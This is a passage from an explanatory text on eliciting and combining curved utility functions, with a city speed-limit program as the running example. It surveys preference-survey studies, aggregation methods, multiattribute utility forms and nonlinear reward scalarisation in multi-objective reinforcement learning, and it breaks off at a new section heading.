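*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues) simulates more severe instability, in which respondents change their preferences partway through a survey, for example by simplifying them or adopting new values. Some surveys try to save time by choosing each question based on earlier answers. In the simulations, this method worked no better than asking random questions when preferences changed drastically and there were many features, because it kept relying on answers that no longer applied. It also lost its advantage when the model was badly wrong about how people decide. An adaptive survey that assumes utility functions are linear may therefore be poor at detecting curvature.

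Wojtowicz and colleagues tested for curvature directly by fitting a linear and a quadratic logit to each person's choices in four datasets and comparing the two by cross-validation. The datasets covered kidneys, the Moral Machine, the distribution of donated food, and people's preferences among answers from language models.

| Data | Answers per person | Numbers to estimate, linear / quadratic | Accuracy, linear / quadratic | Log loss, linear / quadratic | People the quadratic helped |
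|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 5 / 10 | 87.8% / 89.1% | 0.285 / 0.263 | 56 of 77 |
| Donated food | 45 | 7 / 14 | 79.5% / 77.6% | 0.447 / 0.542 | 3 of 19 |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 20 / 40 | 60.1% / 58.6% | 1.005 / 2.024 | 1 of 200 |
| Language-model answers | 57 | 15 / 30 | 74.5% / 77.3% | 0.512 / 0.544 | 1,079 of 2,387 |

Log loss penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the answer a person chose, so lower values are better. A model that always assigned a probability of 50% would score 0.693.

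The quadratic model does best on both measures only for kidneys. On the repeated questions it reached 92.5%, close to the ceiling of 93.1%, compared with 89.9% for the linear model. At least some of these people's utility functions therefore seem to be curved, though the comparison doesn't show in which direction.

For the Moral Machine, the quadratic model has to estimate 40 parameters from 69 answers. That is fewer than two answers per parameter, compared with 48 in the kidney data. With so little data, the model overfits, which means it matches accidents in a person's answers and then predicts new answers with too much confidence. Even the linear model, which predicts 60% of the answers correctly, has a worse log loss than a coin toss. The quadratic model's failure on the Moral Machine data is therefore no evidence that people's curves are straight.

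Wojtowicz and colleagues squared the count of each type of character separately, which tests whether a second doctor adds less than the first. They also tried adding every product of two counts, but the results were no better. A designer interested in the total number of deaths could add only the square of that total, which takes one extra parameter instead of 20. A hierarchical model like the one from 2018 could also pool information about the curvature across respondents.

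If people's utilities are really quadratic, a system that treats them as linear loses only 1.1% of the achievable welfare in kidney allocation and at most 4.0% in the other data sets. These figures apply to choices like those in the surveys, where the linear and quadratic models rarely disagreed about which option was better on average. A system that chooses between more extreme options could lose more.

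### How the fitting method can choose the shape

Even with four levels, a survey may not determine the curve's shape. For *Choice-based preference disaggregation concerning vehicle technologies*, Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando interviewed 128 potential car buyers in Portugal. Each answered 14 questions, choosing among three vehicles that differed in price, range, fuel cost and emissions. The researchers excluded the eight people who chose a vehicle that was no better than another in any respect.

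They used linear programming instead of a logit to find piecewise-linear curves that give the chosen vehicle the highest score or, where this is impossible, minimize the total shortfall. The method found a perfect fit for 43 of the 120 remaining people. Most of the others had contradicted themselves. For example, 15% of respondents preferred one vehicle to another in one question and reversed the preference when the third vehicle changed, which no fixed set of curves can reproduce. These respondents apparently didn't want to pick the most expensive of the three.

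For most people, many sets of curves fit their answers equally well. Dias and colleagues therefore added a tie-breaking step that makes the flattest part of any curve as steep as possible, while keeping the error on every answer within the original total. This pulls the curves towards straight lines with equal weights.

| Shape | Share of curves before the tie-break | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20% | 32% |
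| Concave | 27% | 25% |
| Convex | 12% | 5% |
| S-shaped | 25% | 31% |
| Other | 17% | 7% |

The most common shape changed from concave to linear even though the survey answers were the same. For price alone, the number of people with a linear curve rose from 6 to 58. Anyone who reports that a population's curves are mostly concave or mostly linear should therefore explain how the fitting method selects among curves that fit the answers equally well.

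In this case there is some reason to trust the straighter curves. The participants also ranked six realistic vehicles after a longer interview in which they built their curves step by step. The curves from the tie-break fit these rankings better than the original ones did, with an average error of 0.044 instead of 0.097, but they reproduced the full ranking for only three people.

### Personal risk and inequality between people

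A curve that describes the risks people accept for themselves may not describe what they want for others. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, recruited 300 people in the UK and analysed data from 297. The researchers described five lives, from a very happy one to one of illness and loneliness. Respondents typically rated these lives 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for life satisfaction.

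In a medical setting, respondents chose between a guaranteed life, such as the one rated 6, and a gamble between the lives rated 8 and 4. In a policy setting, they chose between giving everyone the middle life and making some people better off and others worse off, without knowing which group they would be in. The chance of the worse life started at 1 in 2 and fell until the respondent accepted the gamble or the chance reached 1 in a million.

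If a person is indifferent when the chance of the worse life is p, then

λ = (u(6) − u(4)) / (u(8) − u(6)) = (1 − p)/p

A straight curve has a λ of 1, and a concave one has a λ above 1. The median λ was 2.2 in the medical questions and 6.1 in the policy questions that didn't involve death. When Cooper and colleagues averaged each person's answers to the questions without death, 79% were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality. About 73% were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, though the paper's text and table differ on whether that figure includes people who were equally averse to both. People who were more averse to one tended to be more averse to the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Neither attitude was related to political views.

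The λ values are approximate because the researchers placed each person's point of indifference between the gamble they refused and the one they accepted. Someone who refused the gamble at 1 in 2 and accepted it at 1 in 5 received a λ of 2.2, while someone who refused at 1 in 5 and accepted at 1 in 10 received 6.1. The two medians are therefore only one step apart. A person with a straight curve who happened to refuse the gamble at 1 in 2 would also score 2.2, so the share of people with concave curves may be too high.

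The finding that people are more cautious for society than for themselves is more reliable, since both sets of questions used the same steps. But the two sets also differed in setting, and the medical questions always came first. Part of the caution may also come from probability weighting. When the researchers corrected for it, they found a similar pattern but weaker aversion to both risk and inequality. A designer who measures a curve with personal gambles and then uses it to distribute injuries among residents would probably still understate how much the residents dislike inequality.

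### Combining people who disagree

So far each respondent has had a separate curve, but the speed-limit program has to make one decision for everyone. A city might have two residents, one whose disutility curve steepens (β = 2) and one whose curve flattens (β = 0.5).

| Injuries | Disutility with β = 2 | Disutility with β = 0.5 | Average of the two curves | Curve with the average exponent, 1.25 |
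|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 75 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average of the two curves is almost straight, never more than 0.07 from the straight line, while each resident's curve is up to 0.25 away from it. An analyst who saw only the average would conclude that people in this city give each additional injury about the same weight, which is true of neither resident. In the earlier choice between 50 certain injuries and an even chance of 100 or none, a program using the average curve would score the two options almost equally, although the residents have clear and opposite preferences.

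Averaging the exponents gives a different curve from averaging the curves themselves, and the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, but averaging their logarithms gives an exponent of 1, which makes the curve a straight line. Quadratic and piecewise-linear terms avoid this problem because averaging their coefficients gives the same result as averaging the curves.

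However, logit coefficients include each person's sensitivity, so a resident with a sensitivity of 20 would count four times as much as one with a sensitivity of 5, just for answering more consistently. The analyst should put the curves on a common scale first. The worked examples scale every curve to run from 0 to 1, while Cooper and colleagues gave each person's curve the same standard deviation across the UK's actual spread of life satisfaction. Either choice is a judgement about how to compare one person's utility with another's, and survey answers can't show which comparison is right.

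The method used to combine individual estimates of β can also reverse a decision. Suppose 80 of 100 residents have a β of 0.5 and the other 20 have a β of 2. The choice is between 30 certain injuries and an even chance of 100 injuries or none.

| Method | 30 certain injuries | The gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the curves | disutility 0.46 | disutility 0.50 | certain injuries |
| Average the exponents (β = 0.8) | disutility 0.38 | disutility 0.50 | certain injuries |
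| Majority vote | 20 votes | 80 votes | gamble |
| Follow a resident picked at random | 20% chance | 80% chance | usually the gamble |

The 80 residents lose under averaging because their preference is weak. For them, the certain injuries have a disutility of 0.55 and the gamble 0.50, while for the other 20 the figures are 0.09 and 0.50. A vote doesn't measure this difference in strength. The UK data show the same effect. Average life satisfaction there was 7.45. When Cooper and colleagues averaged people's curves for inequality, an equal 6.53 for everyone was as good as the actual distribution. With the median curve, which works like a majority vote, the equivalent level was 5.69.

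Averaging has a good theoretical justification. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if society's preferences obey expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then its utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But averaging rewards people who exaggerate. If the 80 residents claimed a β of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the average disutility of the certain injuries would rise to 0.51 and the program would choose the gamble. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that two other methods don't reward exaggeration: voting on each decision separately, where only the side a person takes counts, and following a person picked at random.

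Following a random person, though safe, produced 15.7% less welfare in the kidney data than the choice that maximises total welfare, and 41.8% less in the Moral Machine data. Respondents to the kidney surveys mostly agreed on which features should count in a patient's favour but differed on how much, while Moral Machine respondents often disagreed on whether a feature should count for or against someone. An analyst who fits one logit to everybody's answers has also chosen a way to combine their preferences, perhaps without noticing. According to the same proofs, such a model has the same average effect on each person's welfare as answering every question the way a random respondent would.

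Designers can also keep the average while protecting the people who do worst under it. Wojtowicz and colleagues set a minimum welfare for each person, which in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In the data on language-model answers, this removed the worst outcomes, but the higher they set the minimum, the more average welfare fell.

Grouping respondents by the shape of their curves avoids the misleading straight line, because the analyst can report that 80 residents have one curve and 20 have another. The analyst has to form the groups from the survey answers. Sorting the UK respondents by party would have hidden their differences, since supporters of every large party included people with very different curves. Even with these groups, the program still has to make a single decision from several curves.

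The most informative approach is to group the curves first, then compare the choice based on the average with the result of a vote. The method hardly matters if the two agree, but if they differ, as with the 30 injuries, the designer should take the case to the city council and report the size of each group and how strongly its members feel. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) warn in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that no method of combining preferences can show by itself that the result is right, so the council also has to defend its choice on other grounds.

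## Combining the curves and testing whether the decision depends on them

Once the designer has a curve for time saved and another for injuries, the program needs weights to add them. The meaning of each weight depends on the range and shape of its curve. Adding is also only one way to combine curves. An analyst can often check whether these choices change the decision before asking the director more questions.

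### What a weight means

A swing weight is the importance of moving one attribute from its worst level to its best in the range considered. To measure it, the analyst asks the director to imagine an option that saves no time and injures 100 people, and to choose which attribute to move to its best level. Suppose the director picks injuries. The analyst gives that improvement 100 points and asks how many points a saving of 100 thousand hours deserves. If the answer is 67, dividing each score by the total of 167 gives weights of about 0.6 for injuries and 0.4 for time saved.

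Suppose the analyst learns that no option would injure more than 30 people, and shortens the range to match. The director still cares as much about each injury, but the improvement from worst to best is smaller, so the weight on injuries has to fall by an amount that depends on the curve. Thirty injuries have 30% of the disutility of 100 if the curve is straight, 9% if β = 2, and 55% if β = 0.5. Once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the weight on injuries is 0.31, 0.12 or 0.45, respectively.

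People adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found this with both methods it tested, although the error was smaller when the researchers estimated weights by regression than when they asked for ratios directly. Fischer (1995) found that when people rated each attribute's importance, their weights did not change with the range. A question such as "Are injuries more important than time?" doesn't specify how many injuries or how much time.

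### Bending the curves after setting the weights

A reduction of 100 injuries is hard to picture, so an analyst might set the weights with a smaller trade-off. Suppose the director says that saving 30 thousand hours with 20 injuries would be exactly as good as saving no time with no injuries. With straight curves, 0.30 · w_b = 0.20 · w_h, which again gives w_b = 0.4 and w_h = 0.6.

The designer then bends the curves by setting α = 0.5 and β = 2, but leaves the weights unchanged. To make up for 20 injuries, the program now needs a time utility of 1.5 · 0.04 = 0.06, which a saving of 360 hours provides. The director had asked for 30,000 hours. Matching that answer would require raising w_h/w_b from 1.5 to √0.3/0.04, or about 13.7.

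Weights that come from comparing the full ranges stay correct when a curve changes, because every curve still runs from 0 to 1. If the weights come from the director's answer to any other question, the designer should store that answer and recalculate the weights each time a curve changes.

How the analyst measures the curves also affects what it means to add them. In an exchange printed in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Smith asks whether preferential independence, a condition explained below, is enough to justify an additive score. Dyer agrees that it is but adds that an analyst who draws each curve separately, without trading it off against another attribute, is implicitly measuring strength of preference. An analyst who distrusts judgements of strength of preference should therefore build the time curve from trade-offs with injuries, or the injury curve from trade-offs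 with time.

### When adding is valid

Decision analysts distinguish three conditions under which attributes are independent. The questions in the table assume that the program also scores traffic noise.

| Condition | Meaning | Question for the director |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential independence | Trade-offs between some attributes don't depend on the levels of the others | How many hours make up for ten more injuries if the streets are quiet? What if they are noisy? |
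| Utility independence | Preferences among gambles on one attribute don't depend on the levels of the others | What certain saving is as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing if there are no injuries? What if there are 100? |
| Additive independence | Preferences among gambles depend only on each attribute's own probabilities, not on which levels occur together | Is an even chance of the best of everything or the worst of everything as good as an even chance of "much time saved, many injuries" or "little time saved, few injuries", with noise held fixed? |

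Additive independence implies utility independence, which implies preferential independence. With three or more attributes, preferential independence among all of them is enough for an additive score to rank outcomes that are certain. With only two, the analyst must also check that trade-offs from different starting points are consistent with one another. An additive score can rank gambles correctly only if the director's preferences satisfy additive independence.

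Utility independence fails in Abbas's example of a cancer patient choosing between chemotherapy and radiotherapy, which affect both quality of life and money. In perfect health the patient is risk-neutral about money, so an even chance of nothing or $1 million is worth $500,000. In worse health the patient is risk-averse about money, and under Abbas's formula the same gamble is worth about $409,000 at a quality of life of 0.2. No single curve for money can produce both values, so Abbas uses a curve for quality of life whose bend depends on the amount of money.

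Tamura, in *Multi-agent utility theory for ethical conflict resolution*, describes a fuller test. The analyst measures one attribute's curve three times, with the other attribute at its worst, middle and best levels. If the three curves are almost identical, utility independence holds. If they differ, the analyst checks whether mixing the curves from the worst and best levels reproduces the middle one. If it does, the analyst can build the score from those two curves.

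Tamura designed the method for disputes over projects such as airports, where the attributes are the disutilities of local residents and of the developer. In his model, utility independence represents each side insisting on its own interests, and dependence represents a willingness to make concessions.

### The additive and multiplicative forms

To write the two forms, let each utility uᵢ run from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best. For injuries this means u_h = 1 − d(h). The additive form is

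U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

with constants kᵢ that add up to 1. If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, but additive independence may fail, the form is

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Each kᵢ is the utility of an outcome with attribute i at its best and everything else at its worst. Setting all the utilities to 1 gives an equation for K. If the kᵢ add up to 1, K is zero and the additive form applies. If they add up to more than 1, K is negative, and if they add up to less, K is positive. (When each attribute is utility independent of the rest but some groups are not, Abbas gives a longer formula with a separate constant for every combination of attributes.)

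With only time and injuries, multiplying out the brackets gives

U = k_b · u_b + k_h · u_h + (1 − k_b − k_h) · u_b · u_h

To find k_b, the analyst can ask the director to compare a certain outcome, saving 100 thousand hours and injuring 100 people, with a gamble that gives either the best of both attributes or the worst of both. k_b is the chance of the best result that makes the two options equally good. Suppose the director says 50%. The analyst finds k_h in the same way, but the certain outcome is now saving no time and injuring nobody. Suppose the director says 70%. The constants add up to 1.2, which is more than 1, so K is negative, at about −0.57.

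### What bending the curves cannot do

An additive program gives the same score to the two coin tosses that illustrated Aumann's definition of risk aversion. The hedged toss gives either high benefit with high harm or low benefit with low harm. The all-or-nothing toss gives either high benefit with low harm or low benefit with high harm. The two tie whatever the weights and exponents are, so a designer who wants the program to avoid the risk of low benefit and high harm together can't get that behavior by making the curves steeper or flatter.

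The missing property is multivariate risk aversion, a preference for the hedged toss. The multiplicative form has this property when K is negative. With the director's constants, and each attribute at either its best or its worst, the hedged toss has an expected utility of (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the all-or-nothing toss. A positive K produces a preference for the all-or-nothing toss. In the extreme case, both constants are zero and the score is the product u_b · u_h, so any outcome that is worst on either attribute scores 0. The hedged toss then has an expected score of 0, while the all-or-nothing toss still has 0.5.

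A program that maximised the expected product score for antidepressants would therefore rank all-or-nothing tosses above the alternative, while one that maximised the expected logarithm of that score would rank the two equally.

Another way to add multivariate risk aversion is to apply a concave function f to the whole additive score. Abbas shows that an exponential f turns the sum into a product, which gives the multiplicative form, while a logarithmic f generally gives neither the additive nor the multiplicative form. Suppose the additive score is s = 0.4 · u_b + 0.6 · u_h and f(s) = 1 − e^(−s). Both tosses have an average score of 0.5, but the hedged toss is now equivalent to a guaranteed score of 0.495 and the all-or-nothing toss to a guaranteed score of only 0.380.

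Since f always rises, it doesn't change any choice between outcomes that are certain, so the designer can settle the trade-offs first and add risk aversion afterwards. But f also makes the program more risk-averse about time and injuries separately. Abbas points out that the designer can't choose those attitudes independently once the additive score and f are fixed.

### Varying the exponents

The analyst can test whether the decision depends on the curves by varying the exponents over their plausible range and recording where the choice changes. In the earlier example with three options, A saves the most time and injures the most people, C injures nobody, and B lies between them. The table shows the program's choice as α rises from near zero to 2. The middle column keeps both weights equal. In the last column, the analyst recalculates the weights for each pair of exponents so that saving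 20 thousand hours exactly offsets 20 injuries, as it does when the weights are equal and both curves are straight.

| Harm curve | Choice with equal weights | Choice with recalculated weights |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | C until α = 1.24, then A | C until α = 0.65, then A |
| β = 1 | C until α = 0.31, B until 0.82, then A | C until α = 0.76, B until 0.94, then A |
| β = 2 | C until α = 0.05, B until 0.56, then A | C until α = 0.76, B until 1.58, then A |

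Increasing the curvature of the harm curve from β = 1 to β = 2 widens the range of α over which the program chooses A, the most dangerous option, if the weights are equal, but narrows it if the weights are recalculated. Equal weights fix the disutility of 100 injuries, so more curvature lowers the disutility of A's 55 injuries. The recalculated weights instead fix the disutility of 20 injuries, and more curvature then raises the disutility of A's 55. Because the result depends on which value is fixed, a sensitivity test should hold constant whatever the director actually judged.

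If the director's answers put α between 0.4 and 0.5 and β between 1 and 2, the program always chooses B with equal weights and C with recalculated weights. Narrowing those ranges further would not change either choice, so the analyst should ask about the weights instead.

The analyst should also record how much the program would lose by choosing the wrong option, because the top two options have nearly equal scores near the values of α and β where the preferred option changes. For example, at α = 0.80 and β = 1 with equal weights, B's score is only 0.005 higher than A's.

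A table like this becomes too large when there are many attributes. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis uses random sampling instead. A computer draws many sets of preferences that fit what the director has said and counts how often each option comes first. In *Modelling uncertainty in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, Durbach and Calder (2016) simulated decision makers with multiplicative utility and found that this method approximated their true rankings fairly well from limited information about their preferences.

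### Options that win under every curve

Sometimes one option is better whatever the shape of the curve. Suppose three sets of speed limits save the same amount of time, and each has two equally likely outcomes for injuries.

| Plan | Injuries | Expected disutility, β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 or 40 | 0.540 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Q | 30 or 50 | 0.627 | 0.400 | 0.170 |
| R | 0 or 70 | 0.418 | 0.350 | 0.245 |

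For any number n, the chance of more than n injuries is never higher under P than under Q, and for some n it is lower. This is first-order stochastic dominance, so P is better than Q under every curve on which more injuries are worse. Abbas notes that in such cases the analyst doesn't need utilities.

P does not dominate R in this sense, because R might injure nobody. Second-order stochastic dominance is a weaker test that compares the expected number of injuries beyond each number n. The expected number beyond 0 is 30 for P and 35 for R, and the expected number beyond 40 is 0 for P and 15 for R. P's number is no higher than R's at any n, so P is better under every disutility curve that is straight or steepening. R may be better under a flattening curve, as it is with β = 0.5. For benefits, the analyst compares expected shortfalls below each level, and an option with a smaller shortfall at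 every level is better under every rising concave curve.

With an additive score, the analyst can apply these tests to each attribute separately. An option that has first-order dominance over the others on both time and injuries scores highest whatever the curves and weights. But among A, B and C, the options that save more time also cause more injuries, so none dominates another. Dominance tests are more useful for removing poor options from a long list than for deciding how much time is worth an injury.

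### Simulations of the cost of straight lines

If neither test settles the decision, the analyst has to judge whether measuring the curves is worth the effort. Theodor Stewart of the University of Cape Town studied this by simulating decision makers with known preferences and checking how well simpler models reproduced their rankings. In *Use of Piecewise Linear Value Functions in Interactive Multicriteria Decision Support*, he concluded that the model must represent nonlinearity, which he did using curves made of straight segments. Asking decision makers for points of indifference also worked much better than asking only which option they preferred.

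Stewart's later simulations suggest that the shape of each attribute's utility curve matters more than the rule for combining the curves. In *Simplified approaches for multicriteria decision making under uncertainty* (1995), replacing the full utility model with an additive one barely changed the rankings, while getting the individual curves right was by far the most critical step. *Robustness of additive value function methods in MCDM* (1996) found that additive scores work well if other errors are moderate and the analyst models carefully enough how the value of further improvements changes. Both results come from many simulated problems, so they don't rule out large errors when one failure would ruin several attributes together.

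Durbach (2003), in *The treatment of uncertainty in multicriteria decision making*, found that replacing curves with straight lines did less damage than Stewart had found. Using one segment per curve instead of four worsened the additive model's rankings by 0.36 positions on one measure and 0.56 on another, while leaving out an attribute worsened them by 1.56 and 0.81. Durbach attributed the difference from Stewart's result to the shape of the curves. His simulated curves all started below the straight line and then crossed above it, so the line was a fair approximation. Stewart had also included curves that lay entirely on one side of the line. The power curves in the speed-limit program do too, so Durbach's result is weak evidence that straight lines would work well there.

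Curvature causes another error if the program replaces an uncertain forecast with its average, because a concave curve gives the average a higher utility than the uncertain forecast itself. Durbach and Stewart (2009), in *Using expected values to simplify decision making under uncertainty*, found that some simplified models were highly sensitive to extreme nonlinearity. Durbach (2010), in *Simplified models for multi-criteria decision analysis under uncertainty*, found that the full utility model's advantage grew as the curves became more curved, but shrank as the number of options and attributes increased.

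There is still a good case for simple models. Durbach and Stewart (2012), in *A comparison of simplified value function approaches for treating uncertainty*, found that avoiding mistakes in the inputs mattered more than the choice of simplified model, though a model using a few quantiles of each forecast did best overall. Katsikopoulos, Durbach and Stewart (2018), in *When should we use simple decision models?*, reviewed research for and against simple models. Simple models can be more accurate than complex ones for frequently repeated tasks such as forecasting. For one-off decisions with many stakeholders, they can at best come close to complex models, although people may find them easier to understand and trust.

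Part of this difference comes from how researchers measure success. They usually score the simulations against the full utility model, so a simpler model can match it but never beat it. They score forecasts against actual outcomes, so a complex model can do worse than a simpler one by fitting noise, as the quadratic model did with the Moral Machine answers.

The designer can reasonably use a straight line for time saved if the city's options save similar amounts of time, or if every plausible exponent leads to the same choice. Otherwise the designer should measure a few points on the curve and join them. The multiplicative form is worth the extra questions when the director clearly prefers the hedged toss and errors in the time and injury forecasts tend to occur together.

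## Building the curves into a machine that learns or plans

So far the speed-limit program has compared a few finished options. Now suppose the city installs electronic signs, lets the program change the limits every few minutes, and wants it to learn from experience which limits work. Engineers usually build such systems with reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) to collect as much reward as it can. Standard methods need a single reward, so an engineer with two objectives has to combine them into one. This is called scalarisation, and the simplest way to do it is to multiply each objective by a fixed weight and add the results.

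### Balanced policies that no weights select

Suppose the program could learn any of three policies, and each day's results score between 0 and 10 for time saved and for safety. One policy scores 10 for time and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for time and 10 for safety, and a balanced one scores 4 for each. If the program adds the scores with a weight of w on time and 1 − w on safety, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the extreme policies totals at least 5, so the program never chooses the balanced one. If it adds the square roots of the two scores instead, the extreme policies total 3.16 each and the balanced one totals 4.

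When the program maximizes a weighted sum of the two scores, no choice of weights ranks a balanced policy worth (c, c) first unless c is at least 5, but when it maximizes the sum of their square roots, a c of 2.5 is enough. An engineer who retrains the program with many different weights to find every possible compromise will therefore miss the balanced policies with c between 2.5 and 5.

### Curving the average or each outcome

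Suppose the program can also toss a coin every morning to choose between the two extreme policies. Its results then average (5, 5). Applying the square-root curve before averaging leads to a different choice than applying it afterward.

| Policy | Equal weights, no curve | Curve applied to the averages | Curve applied to each day, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) every day | 5 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
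| (4, 4) every day | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 5 | 4.47 | 3.16 |

In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) recommend applying the curved utility function to the average results when people care about averages over many runs, and to the outcome of each run when each run matters by itself.

The choice depends on what counts as one outcome. If good days for drivers and good days for pedestrians make up for each other, the outcome is the whole year. A daily coin toss almost guarantees a year that averages close to (5, 5), so a program that curved each year's daily average would also score it at about 4.47. But if the program tossed the coin once and kept to the result all year, neither possible year would average (5, 5). And if a safety score of 0 means that a pedestrian dies, a safe day afterwards doesn't make up for the death.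 In the last two cases, the engineer should curve each outcome.

Applying the utility curve to average outcomes can make a randomized policy better than every deterministic one, which never happens in standard reinforcement learning. If the curve is applied to each outcome before averaging, choosing between two policies by coin toss yields the average of their scores, so it can't beat the better policy.

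Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, allow a curve in both places:

score = G(average of F(outcome))

F curves each outcome, and G curves the averages. With this form, a designer can rank a coin flip that picks which of two people dies above both a victim fixed in advance and a coin flip that decides whether both people die or neither does. None of the five social welfare functions for deaths could produce this ranking. For example, let F record whether each person survives (1 or 0) and the square of the number of deaths, and let G add the square roots of the two survival chances and subtract the average of the squared number of deaths. The coin flip that picks one victim then scores 0.41, the fixed victim scores 0, and the coin flip that decides for both scores −0.59.

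### Rewards that arrive step by step

A learning program receives its rewards in pieces, and applying a curve to each piece can rank plans differently from applying it to the total. Suppose one plan saves 36 hours in a single period of the day and another saves 4 hours in each of four periods. The totals are 36 and 16, so any rising curve applied to the total favours the first plan. But the square roots of the pieces add up to 6 for the first plan and 8 for the second, so applying a square root to each piece favours the second.

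As with injuries counted district by district, the result also depends on how often the program takes a reading. If a steady saving totals 100 hours a day, the square roots add up to 10 with one reading a day and to 49 with one reading an hour.

Applying the curve to the total is harder, because the best action can depend on the past. Suppose the program is choosing among the three policies for the afternoon, after a morning of (2, 0). The day's totals would be (12, 0), (2, 10) or (6, 4), with square-root scores of 3.46, 4.58 and 4.45, so the program should choose the safest policy. After a morning of (0, 0) it should choose the balanced one, even though the traffic at noon may look the same in both cases.

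Many learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the next reward plus the value of the situation that follows. Vamplew and colleagues point out that totals passed through a curve don't add up this way. They also warn about reward shaping, in which engineers add small extra rewards as hints. Under certain conditions these hints leave the best policy unchanged, but that may no longer be true if engineers apply a curve to the hints and the real rewards together.

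An engineer might hope to avoid the problem by finding a better reward for each step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that in general there isn't one. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and action. The total reward for a history usually discounts each later step by a further factor γ. Suppose γ is at least 0.5 (in practice it is usually 0.9 or more) and two Markovian rewards rank all possible histories in the same order. Their totals must then satisfy

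T₁ = b · T₂ + a

with b positive. A risk-averse curve leaves the order of the totals unchanged but alters the gaps between them, which this equation doesn't allow. No Markovian reward can therefore reproduce an exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of another reward's total.

They also prove a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem. If some Markovian reward ranks all policies the same way as the designer's combination of several objectives, then so does a fixed weighted sum of those objectives. Apart from trivial cases, a Markovian reward therefore can't express combinations based on square roots of averages, or rules such as "maximise whichever objective is doing worse" or "keep safety above a threshold, then maximise time".

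Both results apply only when the reward must rank every policy correctly. If the designer only needs the best policy to rank first, and that policy always does the same thing in the same situation, some Markovian reward is enough. The result about curves also covers every conceivable history. If the program can never reach the same situation by two routes, a Markovian reward can reproduce any curve, but the designer has to know the environment in detail and write a new reward for each new environment.

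The usual solution is to include the running total in what the program observes. Kim and colleagues then reward each step by how much it raises the curved total:

reward = F(total after the step) − F(total before the step)

With a square-root curve, four readings of 25 hours each earn rewards of 5.00, 2.07, 1.59 and 1.34, which add up to 10, the square root of 100. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the running total is now part of the situation. An earlier method gave the program the whole curved total at the end, so the program got less information about which actions helped. The drawback of both methods is that the program has to learn what to do in each traffic situation for many different running totals.

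### Curves that protect the worst objective

If every objective has a concave curve, an improvement adds most to the score when it goes to the objective that is doing worst. Researchers call this a soft maximin, because a strict maximin rule considers only the worst objective. They have tested several curves of this kind, including three with long names and short acronyms:

| Curve | Formula | At −3 | At 3 | At 10 |
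|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELA | 1 − e^(−x) | −19.1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| SFELLA | ln(x + 1) above zero, 1 − e^(−x) below | −19.1 | 1.39 | 2.40 |
| LELA | x + 1 − e^(−x) | −22.1 | 3.95 | 11.00 |

ELA equals an older function, MORE, plus 1, so the two lead to the same decisions. A fourth function, SEBA, leaves the main objective linear and subtracts the square of any shortfall in safety.

The designers of SFELLA tested these functions in four small grid worlds, each with a main task and a safety objective. In Breakable Bottles, an agent delivers two bottles along a corridor and might drop one if it carries both at once. Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up what it drops. In Sokoban, it has to push a box out of its way without trapping the box in a corner. In Doors, it should close the doors it goes through. The agents forecast the future reward for each objective separately,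 applied the curve to each forecast and averaged the results. The baselines were a plain sum, MORE, and a threshold rule under which the agent brings safety up to a set level before it pursues the main task.

Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. With the original rewards, the threshold rule eventually performed as well as possible in all four worlds, so the curves could improve on it only by reducing mistakes during learning. SFELLA did best during learning in the widest range of worlds and reward scales, though it did badly in Sokoban. Its lead was clearest in Breakable Bottles, where the threshold agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful because every way of finishing the task risked violating its safety threshold.

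The researchers expected SFELLA to cope better than the threshold rule with changes in the scale of the rewards. When they changed the scale of the safety rewards, SFELLA did better in 5 of 16 cases and worse in 2. Its exponential part kept the same coefficient at every scale, so it should be somewhat sensitive to these changes.

SEBA did worse than the plain sum because the safety rewards in these worlds measured the change in safety at each step, while SEBA's curve needs the current total shortfall. For example, an agent that closed a door received a positive safety reward, which SEBA's formula doesn't allow.

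In a second set of experiments, agents had to balance food and drink, which were in different places, and collecting one used up the other. The agent with the plain sum settled on one resource, much as a weighted sum picks an extreme policy, while MORE and SFELLA collected both. The researchers then added gold. When gold was most valuable, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it and gave up only a little food and drink, while the MORE agent spent 40. Beyond a certain point, MORE collected gold less often as gold became more valuable, because MORE's curve is almost flat for large gains. All of these worlds have only a few squares, so they illustrate how the curves behave but are weak evidence about larger systems.

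### Algorithms for larger problems

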